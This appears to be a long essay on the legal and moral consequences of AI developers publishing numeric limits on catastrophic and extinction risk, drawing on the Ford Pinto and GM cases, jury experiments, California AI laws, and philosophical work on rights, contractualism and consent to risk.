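Suppose an AI developer's records put the yearly chance of a $500 million cyberattack at 1%, and a safeguard would halve that chance, preventing an expected loss of $2.5 million a year. If the safeguard cost $1 million a year, leaving it out would be negligent under the formula, and the plaintiffs could prove this from the developer's own figures. If it cost $4 million a year, the developer could use the same figures in its defence. So the formula gives a company a reason to act on its estimates, but no general reason to avoid making them.

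To win punitive damages under the California rule that courts applied to the Ford Pinto, plaintiffs had to show "conscious disregard" for the safety of others, meaning that the company knew of the probable danger and deliberately failed to avoid it. A miscalculation alone does not meet that standard, but a written estimate is good evidence of what a company knew.

### The Ford Pinto

In May 1972 a Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and it caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was permanently disfigured. A jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, but the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million (*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.*, California Court of Appeal, 1981).

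Many people know the case for a Ford memo that Mother Jones (1977) published. Ford had compared the benefits of preventing fuel leaks with the cost of the necessary changes:

- **Benefits:** 180 deaths at $200,000 each, 180 serious burn injuries at $67,000 each and 2,100 burned vehicles at $700 each, for a total of about $49.5 million.
- **Costs:** $11 for each of 12.5 million cars and light trucks, for a total of about $137 million.

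Ford prepared its memo valuing a life at $200,000 to argue against a proposed federal regulation, and took that figure from the regulator. *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), by the UCLA law professor Gary Schwartz, corrects the popular story that Ford calculated that paying burned customers would be cheaper than fixing the Pinto. According to a summary of his findings by the litigation blog Overlawyered, the memo concerned American cars in general rather than the Pinto, dealt with rollovers rather than rear-end collisions, and didn't consider the cost of lawsuits.

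The memo also played a smaller part in the trial than its fame suggests. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* describes it as coming to light there, but the appeal court upheld the punitive damages on other evidence. Ford's crash tests had shown that the Pinto's fuel tank could rupture at 21 miles per hour. A different internal report, from 1971, recommended that Ford save $20.9 million by waiting until 1976 to install protection costing $4 to $8 per car. The court inferred that Ford had delayed the repairs by "balancing human lives and limbs against corporate profits", in a passage that White quotes in a law review article.

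The court had to interpret the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour because they had won at trial. But Schwartz also thought it plausible that Ford had rejected about $9 of improvements per car mainly to save money, knowing that more people would die. A company with the same crash tests and delay but no estimate of deaths would still have been in serious trouble.

*The Disaggregated Hand Formula* gives a reason a jury might reject Ford's reasoning without rejecting risk analysis. Ford compared total costs with total benefits, but it could have asked what each person stood to lose. If a life is valued at $1 million instead of $200,000, the expected loss to an average buyer is about $17.50, more than the $11 the change would have cost.

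### General Motors and the Ivey memo

In a 1973 memo, Edward Ivey, a young engineer at General Motors, assumed that fuel fires killed at most 500 people a year in the company's vehicles and valued each death at $200,000. He divided the total by the number of vehicles on the road and got $2.40 per vehicle, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. Ivey made no recommendation, and he added that a human life was "really beyond value, subjectively".

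Lawyers for six people burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu used that memo in *Anderson v. General Motors*. A drunk driver had hit the car from behind and its fuel tank exploded. Panish Shea Ravipudi (2024), the law firm of one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, contrasts the $2.40 with the $8.59 per vehicle it would have cost to put the tank in a safer position. The firm calls the $2.40 a litigation cost, but Ivey had calculated it from a government figure for the value of a life. If moving the tank had prevented all 500 deaths, it would have been worth $8.59 per vehicle as long as a life was valued above about $716,000, even ignoring injuries.

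In July 1999 the jury awarded $107 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages, according to CNNMoney (1999). Geistfeld (2001) quotes one juror as saying of the company, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them." The judge soon cut the punitive damages to $1.09 billion, and GM appealed. Overlawyered reported in 2003 that the company had since settled on undisclosed terms.

The jury had also heard how GM treated the memo. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineer's Memo Returns to Haunt GM* describes how the company's lawyers had persuaded judges for years to exclude it as a young engineer's private exercise. Yet in 1981 Ivey had told those lawyers that he wrote it for the management of GM's Oldsmobile division. He later testified at least 20 times that he could not remember why he had written it. The plaintiffs in *Anderson* used the lawyers' notes to portray GM as deceitful as well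 as callous. GM maintained that it had behaved properly. Nobody can tell how much of the award was for the calculation rather than the concealment.

Keeping the memo out of court had not protected GM from large verdicts either. In 1993 a Georgia jury that never saw it awarded $105 million to the parents of a teenager who had died in a burning GM pickup. An appeals court overturned the verdict, and the parties then settled.

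### Viscusi's experiment

Famous verdicts can't show whether juries generally punish analysis, because each trial differs in many other ways. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested this with almost 500 adults eligible for jury service. Each considered a car accident scenario, and in some scenarios the company had weighed the risk against the cost of making the car safer. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had done this analysis. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, notes that the awards were also larger, even where the company might have balanced risk and cost reasonably. He wasn't surprised, given the outcry over the Pinto.

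The experiment supports the lawyers' fear better than either car case, because the participants were responding to the analysis and not to years of concealment. But they were answering a survey, without hearing witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. Judges can also reduce an award, as they did by 97% in *Grimshaw* and 77% in *Anderson*. In a later experiment that Viscusi reports in *Punitive Damages*, awards varied with how the company's economic analysis was presented at trial, so a company may be able to limit the award by explaining its analysis well.

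Viscusi was mainly concerned with companies that analyse a safety improvement and then decide against it. His result is weaker evidence about a company whose analysis led it to add a safeguard or delay a product. This difference matters for numeric tolerances because they are meant to make a company stop when its risk estimate is too high.

### What a plaintiff could do with an AI developer's number

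Suppose a developer publishes a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year on the chance that its models give essential help to a biological attack killing at least 1,000 people. If such an attack happens, the victims' lawyers will tell the jury that the company had decided in advance what chance of these deaths it would accept. That argument could be very damaging, even if the company's limit was stricter than any its rivals had adopted.

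The limit shows what risk the developer chose to accept, but it doesn't by itself establish what the developer knew, so the lawyers would also want the risk estimate. If the company estimated 1 in a million, within its limit, and released the model, it could argue that it had taken care and been unlucky. If it estimated 1 in 10,000, above its limit, and released the model anyway, it knowingly broke its own rule, and a jury would have an obvious basis for finding conscious disregard.

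Keeping a risk estimate private may not protect a developer. GM never published the Ivey memo, but plaintiffs obtained it anyway. To have no damaging estimate in its files, a developer would have to make no estimate, and victims could then argue that a careful company would have made one.

A developer that wrote down no number would still struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen AI disasters in general, because the safety frameworks, Amodei's 25% estimate and Anthropic's prospectus are all public.

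A company that has given only general warnings about AI could still argue that it had not expected a particular model to cause a particular kind of disaster. Hubinger, for example, gave a high probability of extinction from future AI but called the risk from Anthropic's current models low. A numeric estimate for a particular model and attack would give plaintiffs evidence that the company had considered that specific risk, which general warnings do not. Plaintiffs would still have to prove that the model contributed to the attack.

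### What California's laws provide

The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires already give plaintiffs a document to start from, whether or not it contains a probability.

SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026, creates a system of state-designated auditors for AI. The first draft would have rewarded developers for using it. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a "certification shield" would have given a developer with a certified system a defence against certain civil claims.

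The final version contains no such shield. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can point to the audit as a sign of care, but the jury may still find against the developer. Developers do not have to hire one of these auditors, and failing to follow the law's standards does not create liability by itself.

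SB 813 allows auditors to remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from their annual reports to the state, which cover the auditors' own methods, funding and governance. Nothing in the law prevents a plaintiff from obtaining a developer's risk estimate or a jury from treating it as evidence of callousness, so it changes little for a developer worried about the Pinto and Malibu verdicts.

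### Would protection help?

Legislators could require every developer to estimate its risks and state a limit. A developer could then tell a jury that the law required the calculation, and rivals could no longer gain an advantage by staying silent. But jurors would still decide for themselves what to think of the number. Ford took its value of a life from a federal agency and wrote its memo for a regulatory debate, and the memo still became a symbol of corporate callousness.

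A law could instead protect analysis done in good faith. In American federal courts, plaintiffs already generally can't use a safety improvement made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent. This rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to make their products safer. Legislators could likewise bar plaintiffs from using a risk estimate to argue for punitive damages, while still letting them use it to prove negligence and obtain compensation.

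Complete protection would go too far, because it would cover a developer that estimated a 5% chance of mass death and released its model anyway. A better rule would protect only developers that recorded the estimate before release, let an independent auditor examine it and stayed within their stated limit. That rule would give companies a reason to adopt limits, but also one more reason to produce estimates that fall below them.

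Developers might prefer to disclose their numbers only to a regulator. That would sacrifice much of the public scrutiny that makes published numbers useful, and plaintiffs could still demand the company's own copies for use in court. Confidentiality orders can also fail. A judge fined one lawyer about $8,500 for telling other plaintiffs' lawyers how to ask for the Ivey memo, which he had received under such an order. To make disclosure to a regulator safe for developers, legislators would also have to limit the use of the estimates in court, which again raises the question of which developers deserve protection.

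Liability matters less as the disaster gets larger. At $10 million per death, the largest developers could pay the $10 billion in damages for an attack that killed 1,000 people, but not the $10 trillion for one that killed a million. After human extinction, nobody would be left to award damages or receive them.

Fear of a verdict is therefore a weak reason for a company to refuse to state a tolerance for extinction risk. Plaintiffs in a smaller case might still try to use that number as evidence of the company's attitude to human life, and a judge would have to decide whether it was relevant. Fear of a verdict is a much stronger reason not to state a tolerance for a cyberattack or bioterrorist attack that leaves thousands of victims able to sue.

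## Does stating a limit make extinction risk acceptable?

The main objection to stating a limit on extinction risk is moral and political rather than legal, because nobody would be left to sue. Critics worry that if a developer announced it would accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of its models causing human extinction, the announcement would make an outrageous gamble look like ordinary business.

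This worry combines three claims. The first is that anyone who publishes a limit concedes that the activity may go ahead. The second is that companies will treat the limit as permission and let the risk rise to meet it. The third is that people who hear a shocking figure often enough stop being shocked. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

### What the word "risk" concedes

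The claim about concession comes from older arguments over pollution. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *The Whale and the Reactor*, describes how Americans began in the 1970s to talk about "risks" instead of "hazards" and "dangers". If there is a deep pit beside the path where children walk to school, people expect whoever is responsible to fill it or fence it off, without asking what the pit is good for. But people take risks in the hope of gain, as investors and gamblers do. Campaigners who agree to discuss pollution as a risk therefore tacitly accept that they must weigh it against some benefit, and that they share in that benefit.

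Winner then discusses Love Canal, an abandoned chemical dump in New York State, where a geneticist reported that the waste might be responsible for chromosome damage among residents but urged caution because he had no proper comparison group. Winner objects that whoever dumped the chemicals may have been reckless, while anyone studying the consequences had to be scrupulous. He compares campaigners who enter such debates to a novice joining a poker game with a stacked deck.

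Winner's evidence is mostly about how people use the word, with examples such as a Mobil advertisement that listed accidents involving bathtubs and lawn mowers and praised companies as gamblers. This shows that industry found the vocabulary useful, but not that governments controlled pollution any less because of it. He also grants that "risk" was the right word for early worries about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, because the possible harm was so uncertain. An AI catastrophe is more like that case than like the pit.

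An AI developer that publishes a safety framework has already claimed that building dangerous models is acceptable under certain conditions. Adding a probability makes that claim more explicit, and perhaps easier to attack.

One of Winner's warnings does apply directly to numeric limits. He imagined a rule that would let people quickly go ahead with any new genetic design unless someone had shown that it carried a substantial, quantifiable risk. Loss of control is the danger that AI researchers find hardest to quantify. If a developer applied its limit only to dangers it had estimated, it could go ahead despite the one it understood least. To prevent this, the rule would have to require the developer to show that the risk was below the limit, and count a missing estimate as a failure to show it.

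In *Rationality and Ritual*, the sociologist Brian Wynne made a related criticism of the Windscale Inquiry, a British public hearing on nuclear fuel reprocessing. He saw it as a ritual, with the rules and scope of the debate settled beforehand. He later argued, in *Risk and Environment as Legitimatory Discourses of Technology* (2002), that even environmental critics tend to assume that more science will resolve the uncertainties. A hearing on whether a developer's limit should be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million could similarly leave no time to discuss whether anyone should build superintelligence at all. But a hearing on "adequate safeguards" could be just as narrow, even if it used no numbers.

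People who want to avoid this trap still need to propose something. Winner thought that the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant should never have been built on its stretch of the California coast, whatever the calculations showed. A writer in The New Atlantis, an American magazine, was inclined to agree but couldn't tell what Winner wanted done about it. Someone who thinks that nobody should ever build superintelligence can call for a ban without stating probabilities, but anyone who would allow it under some conditions has to say what those conditions are.

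### A limit as a permission

Critics of tradable emission permits have long called them licences to pollute. Under such a scheme, a government caps total emissions, issues permits up to the cap and lets companies trade them. A company that pollutes less than its permits allow can sell the rest to a dirtier one, so total emissions tend to end up near the cap. The critics add that a company with a permit no longer has to feel that it is doing anything wrong. Defenders reply that companies would have emitted more without the cap.

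Whether a limit on AI risk would encourage developers to take more risk depends on how much they would take without it. If they would have kept the yearly risk at 1 in 100,000, a limit of 1 in 10,000 might tempt them to cut spending on safeguards until the risk had risen tenfold. If they would have run a yearly risk of 1 in 100, the same limit would reduce it by a factor of 100, provided they kept to it.

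JPMorgan's traders behaved roughly as the critics would predict, adding to their positions once the new model had brought them back under their limit. But they had broken the limit before the model changed, so the case is as much an example of weak enforcement as of traders treating a limit as permission to take more risk.

Regulators can reduce the danger by making the limit only part of the rule. Britain's nuclear regulator, for example, requires operators to keep reducing a risk that is already within the upper limit. Under a similar rule, an AI developer couldn't defend dropping a cheap safeguard by pointing out that its risk was still within the limit.

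### Getting used to a figure

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the Challenger disaster and described what she called the normalisation of deviance. NASA's staff kept finding unexpected damage to the rubber seals of the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the crew returned safely, that amount of damage came to seem normal and became the baseline for the next decision. In her account, the staff were mostly following NASA's procedures.

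Feynman described how a number even helped to reassure NASA officials. The seal erosion on one flight was only a third as deep as the cut that had made a seal fail in a test. Officials called this "a safety factor of three", although the seals were not supposed to erode at all.

NASA got used to seeing damage followed by success, which is different from hearing an alarming estimate many times. An AI developer could still drift in the same way. Suppose it releases ten models, each with a 1% chance of disaster, and nothing happens. Its staff may become comfortable with a 1% risk. But ten such releases had about a 90% chance of passing without a disaster, so the staff have learned almost nothing about whether the risk was reasonable to take.

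There is little sign so far that repetition has made people indifferent to extinction estimates. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) reports that Amodei put the risk at 10% to 25% in 2023. Three years later, reporters still treated Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% as news. Marks said that more senior employees at Anthropic tend to be more worried, the opposite of what one would expect if exposure made people indifferent. They do keep working there, however, so they may have become used to acting on their worry without becoming less worried.

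### Weighing a life against money

Psychologists have tested how people react when somebody openly puts a price on a life. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital director. In one version, which the researchers call a taboo trade-off, Robert can save Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant, or spend the $1,000,000 it would cost on other needs, such as equipment and doctors' salaries. In the other, which they call a tragic trade-off, he has only one liver and must choose between Johnny and an equally ill six-year-old. The researchers also varied what Robert decided and whether he found the decision quick and easy or long and difficult.

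Participants then rated the decision and their feelings about it, and the researchers combined these ratings into an outrage score from 1 to 7. The score averaged 5.4 when Robert kept the money for the hospital and 2.5 when he saved Johnny. Participants were more outraged when he deliberated. The score was 1.5 when he saved Johnny quickly and 3.4 when he saved him after long deliberation. When Robert had to choose between two boys, deliberation instead lowered the score, from 4.4 for a quick decision to 3.2 for a slow one, and it made little difference which boy he saved.

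A developer that published a tolerance for extinction would be showing the public that it had carefully considered how many lives to risk for its product. If people reacted as they did to Robert, they would be furious, and a careful explanation of the method might make them angrier. Viscusi's mock jurors also punished companies that had weighed safety against cost. These results are evidence against the fear that a published number would make people complacent.

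The anger is unpleasant for the company, but it is also useful. Participants who read about Johnny and the money were more willing to volunteer for an organ donation campaign than those who read about the two boys. People outraged by a developer's limit might likewise put pressure on the developer or on their government. They can't do this if the developer keeps the limit secret, and the prospect of their anger gives it a reason to keep it secret.

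But outrage is an unreliable check because people also direct it at those who ask necessary questions. Robert provoked more outrage just by thinking before he saved the child. *What's bad is easy* warns that treating a question as taboo can shut out people who would have wanted a say in a policy debate. Companies and regulators will still make decisions that affect the probability of extinction, even if they become afraid to mention it.

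Companies may also be able to avoid the taboo by describing the trade-off differently. Tetlock (2003) reports in *Thinking the unthinkable* that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once somebody describes it as routine or tragic. Dolan (2013) makes a similar argument about war in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, using the case of General George Marshall and chemical weapons to argue that a taboo can stop constraining a decision-maker when it conflicts with another norm. A developer that says it is risking lives for revenue is weighing lives against money, like Robert with the million dollars. If it says that its models will cure diseases, it is claiming to weigh lives against other lives, and the public may judge it much less harshly for the same probability of extinction.

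None of these participants was asked about a small chance of everyone dying. Robert's choice decided the fate of one named child, and people may react less strongly when the harm would fall on everyone and will probably never happen.

### Numbers used against the developers

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, uses a numeric limit to argue against what AI developers are doing. He gave pre-trial testimony in December 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, which PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes at length. Russell said people would accept an extinction risk "closer to 1 in 100 million per year" as reasonable, comparable with the background risk from asteroids. He contrasted this with estimates of around 25% from experts and company leaders, and said that nothing in their statements suggested the risk was anywhere near low enough.

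The estimates of extinction risk are so far above Russell's limit that they hardly need to be accurate. Hubinger thinks the risk within a decade is more than 10%. A 10% risk over a decade is about 1% a year, which is a million times Russell's limit. If Hubinger were overestimating the danger a thousandfold, the risk would still be a thousand times the limit. Russell said that he couldn't tell where the widely quoted estimates come from and that it is very difficult to put a reliable percentage on the risk. His argument fails against someone who thinks the danger is negligible, but the people he is criticising have said publicly that it isn't.

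His claim about what the public would accept is less well supported. People live with the risk from asteroids because they have little choice, and they might refuse an equal risk that a company created for profit. A risk of 1 in 100 million a year also amounts to 80 expected deaths a year in a population of eight billion. Kent thought 120 expected deaths would be too many for a physics experiment, and he derived a limit ten million times stricter than 1 in 100 million a year.

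In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, gave a far higher figure. He wrote that his "Faust parameter", the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, might be as high as 2%. By the break-even formula, accepting a 2% risk means treating the catastrophe as at most 49 times as bad as the answers would be good. At Russell's limit, the total risk would take about two million years to reach 2%.

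Aaronson's 2% shows how a published risk limit can be misunderstood. Some readers took it for his estimate of the danger. When he did estimate the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, he also put it at around 2%. He thought the race at least as likely to help save humanity, and favoured going ahead with extreme caution. Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University in Sweden, presents the 2% as the level of risk below which Aaronson would see no good reason to halt AI development. That version omits what Aaronson wanted in return for the risk, which was answers to the great questions.

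Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model. If Altman may take a 2% risk with GPT-5, he may presumably take it again with GPT-6, and other companies may do the same. After 35 such releases, the chance that humanity had survived would be below 50%. This is the clearest way a limit on extinction risk could turn into a permission, and it could happen even if everyone were honest.

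Häggström declines to publish his own Faust parameter, the highest chance of extinction he would accept. He says only that it is far above 1 in 10³⁰ and far below the present risk, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. That is enough to condemn what developers are doing, but a company that got its estimate down to 0.1% could not learn from him whether that was low enough.

Häggström is also wary of letting calculations of acceptable risk guide policy. According to AI Directory's summary, a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a small chance of extinction may be worth taking because advanced AI could help people escape ageing and death. Häggström wrote that the prospect of policymakers getting hold of the paper "gives me nightmares". When a reader of his newsletter asked for a calculation to support his own double-digit estimate, he refused, because with so much uncertainty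 it would only be "a kind of decoration". He objects to giving numbers unwarranted authority, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

The same reader said he would "absolutely accept 1%" in return for everyone else living good lives of 1,000 years. Häggström thought most people would find this crazy and that somebody should at least ask them. The reader agreed that a study would be interesting, and it could also test Russell's claim.

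### Who publishes, and where the estimate falls

Suppose a developer adopted Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million. If its own estimate were 1% a year, it would have to stop or admit that the risk was a million times the limit. Either way, the limit would not make the risk look acceptable. If its estimate were 1 in a billion, it could advertise its models as ten times safer than required, and outsiders would have no way to check. A published limit is therefore most likely to make an unacceptable risk look acceptable when the company that benefits also supplies an estimate just below the limit.

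A critic such as Russell has no product to defend when he publishes a limit. He can be wrong about what people would accept, but he gains nothing if companies meet his number on paper. A regulator's limit would carry more authority than a critic's or a company's. People could reasonably take compliance as an official judgement that the activity was acceptable, so the concession would be larger than one a company made on its own behalf. A regulator might attract less anger than Robert did, because it would not keep the money. Unlike Russell, it could also order a company to stop.

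Researchers could test how much this matters by showing people the same limit while varying who it is attributed to (a company, a regulator or a critic) and whether the estimated risk is above or below it. They would then ask people whether the work should go ahead.

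## May people be exposed to a small chance of death without their consent?

Suppose a survey found that most people would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction in return for AI's possible benefits. A developer that went ahead on that basis would still risk the lives of everyone who had said no and everyone the survey never reached.

Häggström compares OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to a taxi driver who reaches a canal bridge just as it starts to lift. The driver asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asks, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives a new model might endanger.

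The objection behind this comparison is about rights. If killing people violates their rights, it's hard to see why exposing them to a small chance of being killed would be acceptable. On this view, a risk threshold isn't permissible merely because it is low.

### A right that would forbid driving

Taken strictly, the objection would also rule out most of ordinary life. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that a resident will die, so residents with a right against every risk of death could forbid all driving. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) argues that a right this strict would make human society impossible, which philosophers call the problem of paralysis. A ban on every risk would also ignore the rights of people who want to act. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) tries to reconcile their rights with those of the people they endanger.

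In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how likely an action must be to violate someone's rights before taking that risk is itself a violation. An obvious answer is to choose a cut-off probability, such as one in a million. Nozick considered making the cut-off lower for worse harms, so that an action would violate a person's rights once the expected harm to that person reached a certain level.

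He thought the rights tradition he worked in could not use a cut-off, because it holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. Suppose a life is worth $10 million. A one-in-a-million chance of death is then an expected harm of $10, and a cut-off that allows this risk would also allow stealing $9. Anyone who accepts the risk but condemns the theft needs a reason to be more lenient about small probabilities than about small losses.

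Hansson doubts that a theory of rights can provide a threshold, so the number would have to come from somewhere else. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* similarly concludes that the problem of paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can explain where the threshold lies.

Nozick also saw that an activity's value matters as well as its probability of harm. A railway may endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette would, if the revolver had enough chambers. A society might still allow the railway and ban the game because only the railway is valuable enough. But somebody has to be entitled to make that judgement, and Nozick was imagining a society without a government, where nobody was. A numeric tolerance that specified only a harm, a probability and a period would treat the railway and the game alike.

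### Paying the victims afterwards

Nozick considered letting people do some things to others without consent as long as they paid full compensation. He had in mind cases where getting consent first is impossible or very expensive, for example because nobody knows who the victim will be. Releasing an AI model fits this description, since a developer could not realistically negotiate with eight billion people.

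He excluded acts that people would dread even if they were certain to be compensated. If you know that a stranger may take your car next month and compensate you in full, you won't spend the month in fear, but you probably will if the stranger may break your arm, even if the payment is generous. A small enough chance of harm may frighten nobody, so this condition would exclude some risks and allow others.

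Death is a bigger problem for the scheme, because full compensation has to leave victims no worse off in their own view, and no payment can do that for the dead. Nozick accepted that some injuries may be impossible to compensate. After a biological attack, a developer could at least pay the victims' families, but after extinction it could pay nobody. A promise of compensation therefore cannot justify even a small chance of extinction.

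A related principle in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* is that it is wrong to impose a risk of a harm that could in principle be repaired but is too large for anyone to realistically repair. This limit depends on the size of the harm, so a developer could not satisfy it just by making the harm less likely.

### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions, and then asks what could override it. If a large enough total benefit could override it, a company could endanger one person for another's profit. If each risk had to benefit the person exposed to it, the right would still forbid ordinary activities such as driving, because people in Stockholm gain nothing from a particular stranger's drive through the city.

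People put at risk by other drivers may still gain from a system in which everyone is allowed to drive. People can also exchange risks of different kinds. Someone might be endangered by a nearby factory whose product she never uses, while using the product of a distant factory that endangers somebody else.

Such a system can benefit everyone and still be unjust. Hansson imagines a society in which one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule therefore allows people to be exposed to a risk only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Anyone who imposes a risk then has to justify it to each person exposed, and a developer couldn't do that by citing the total benefits of AI.

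To get a number from the rule, somebody first has to work out who benefits from AI and by how much. If a life is valued at $10 million, a yearly risk of one in a million costs each person about $10. Anyone whose yearly benefit from AI is worth less than that is worse off overall, so the highest risk the rule allows depends on whoever gains least. Hubinger's estimate for AI in general implies a yearly risk of about 1%, which would require every person on Earth to gain about $100,000 a year. This calculation is crude, because people may want much more than 10,000 times as much money to accept 10,000 times the risk. Even if everyone gained enough, some people's shares might still be unfairly small.

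The idea of an exchange of risks also fits AI poorly. Drivers endanger one another, but a farmer in a village without electricity does not expose an AI company's staff to any comparable danger.

### Prospects or outcomes

Contractualism, a moral theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, also requires people to justify their actions to each person affected. An action is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time, without adding them up. In one of Scanlon's examples, a worker named Jones is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and the only way to save him is to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The viewers' annoyance does not outweigh his pain, even if there are millions of them.

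Contractualists disagree about which complaints to compare when the outcome is uncertain. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before the decision, while ex post contractualists look at how people fare in the outcome.

*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the difference with an example from the philosopher Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child an independent 0.1% chance of dying and otherwise leaves them unharmed, so about 1,000 will die.

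An ex post contractualist chooses the first vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Frick chooses the second, because it is the better bet for every child. Suppose full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. The second vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, against 8 for the first. Whatever happened, doctors could tell every family that they had chosen the best vaccine for its child given what they knew. Scanlon originally favoured the ex post approach but changed his position, crediting Frick's work.

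Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive but rejects it. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is weaker than the others. A bystander must let the villain either kill Zeta, who is in the weak box, or shoot at the other 25 boxes, which would disfigure the people inside but leave them alive. On Frick's view, the bystander should save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque, any hostage might be in the weak one. Each has a 1 in 26 chance of being killed, which is a better prospect than almost certain disfigurement, so on Frick's view the bystander should let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should make it acceptable to let that person die.

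His objection matters for AI because nobody knows in advance who would die in an attack carried out with a model's help. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* raises another difficulty. It argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why the victims of useful but risky activities should receive reasonable compensation.

### Eight billion small chances

Suppose a technology exposes each of eight billion people to a one-in-a-million chance of death. If the chances are independent, about 8,000 people will die, almost certainly between 7,700 and 8,300. If the chances are perfectly linked, there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies, and otherwise nobody does. Each person's risk and the expected number of deaths are the same in both cases.

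A limit on each person's risk therefore gives the same answer in both cases. So does Hansson's rule, if the benefits are the same and shared in the same way. Under Frick's view, every complaint in both cases is about a one-in-a-million chance of death. Someone who would lose a leg without the technology has a stronger complaint, so Frick's view would favour using the technology to save the leg, even when about 8,000 people will die as a result.

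Compensation does distinguish between them, since the families of 8,000 victims could receive money and an extinct population could not.

The expected number of deaths is 8,000 in both cases, but Hansson's work suggests a reason to trust this figure less when the chances are linked. People often defend minimising expected deaths by arguing that, over many separate risks, it also minimises actual deaths. This holds for eight billion independent risks, which average out, but not for a single chance of extinction, because either nobody dies or all eight billion people do.

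Anyone who counts future generations will think the linked risk is far worse. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future. A one-in-a-million chance of losing them all is an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than a million times the 8,000.

Ex post contractualism can give the opposite ranking. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, examines cases in which a government can avert a disaster either by costing a man in Florida his leg or by exposing forty million Californians to a 1 in 40 million chance of death each. The risk to each Californian is always the same, but it can take different forms:

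- **Wheel:** A giant roulette wheel picks exactly one Californian, who dies. That person has a full complaint against death, which outweighs the lost leg.
- **Guns:** Forty million guns each have a small, independent chance of firing. There is a 63% chance that at least one person dies, so the worst-off Californian's complaint is 63% as strong as a complaint against certain death.
- **Gas:** A gas will kill either every Californian or, far more probably, none. Even the worst-off Californian has only a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, so the man's leg counts for more.

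By the same reasoning, the 8,000 deaths in the larger example would be harder to justify than the chance of extinction, because at least one death is almost certain. Many people would say this ranking is backwards. Steuwer considers it an objection to the ex post approach, which gives the risk of a first death more weight than the risk of each further death.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, replies that for contractualists, equal expected losses need not be equally easy to justify. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver at a person, with one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing somebody. Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and is owed a justification, while the box may be empty. This distinction doesn't help with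 the present example, since all eight billion people exist whether their risks are linked or independent.

An ex post contractualist could refuse to give a complaint less weight because the harm is unlikely, and so condemn both cases. But almost any choice might kill somebody, so nearly every decision would involve full-weight complaints against death on both sides.

Steuwer's own view depends on why nobody knows who the victims will be. If 8,000 people already carry a gene that makes the technology lethal to them, each has a complaint against certain death, even though nobody can identify them. If pure chance determines the victims after the technology is in use, each has a complaint only against a one-in-a-million risk.

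### Who would have to agree?

Doctors usually need patients' consent before exposing them to a serious risk, and Häggström considers whether the same should apply to AI. He suggests that the closest comparison in the literature may be geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, because it could also affect almost everyone. Wong discussed consent to geoengineering in 2016.

If every person's consent is necessary, any one person can stop the project. Hansson gives the example of a person who vetoes a neighbour's car while the neighbour vetoes that person's coal fire. Häggström reports Hansson's later argument that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, because it leaves individuals unable to opt out.

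Individual consent works when people can refuse a risk without deciding for anyone else, as they can with many vaccines. Nobody can individually refuse the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic or of extinction.

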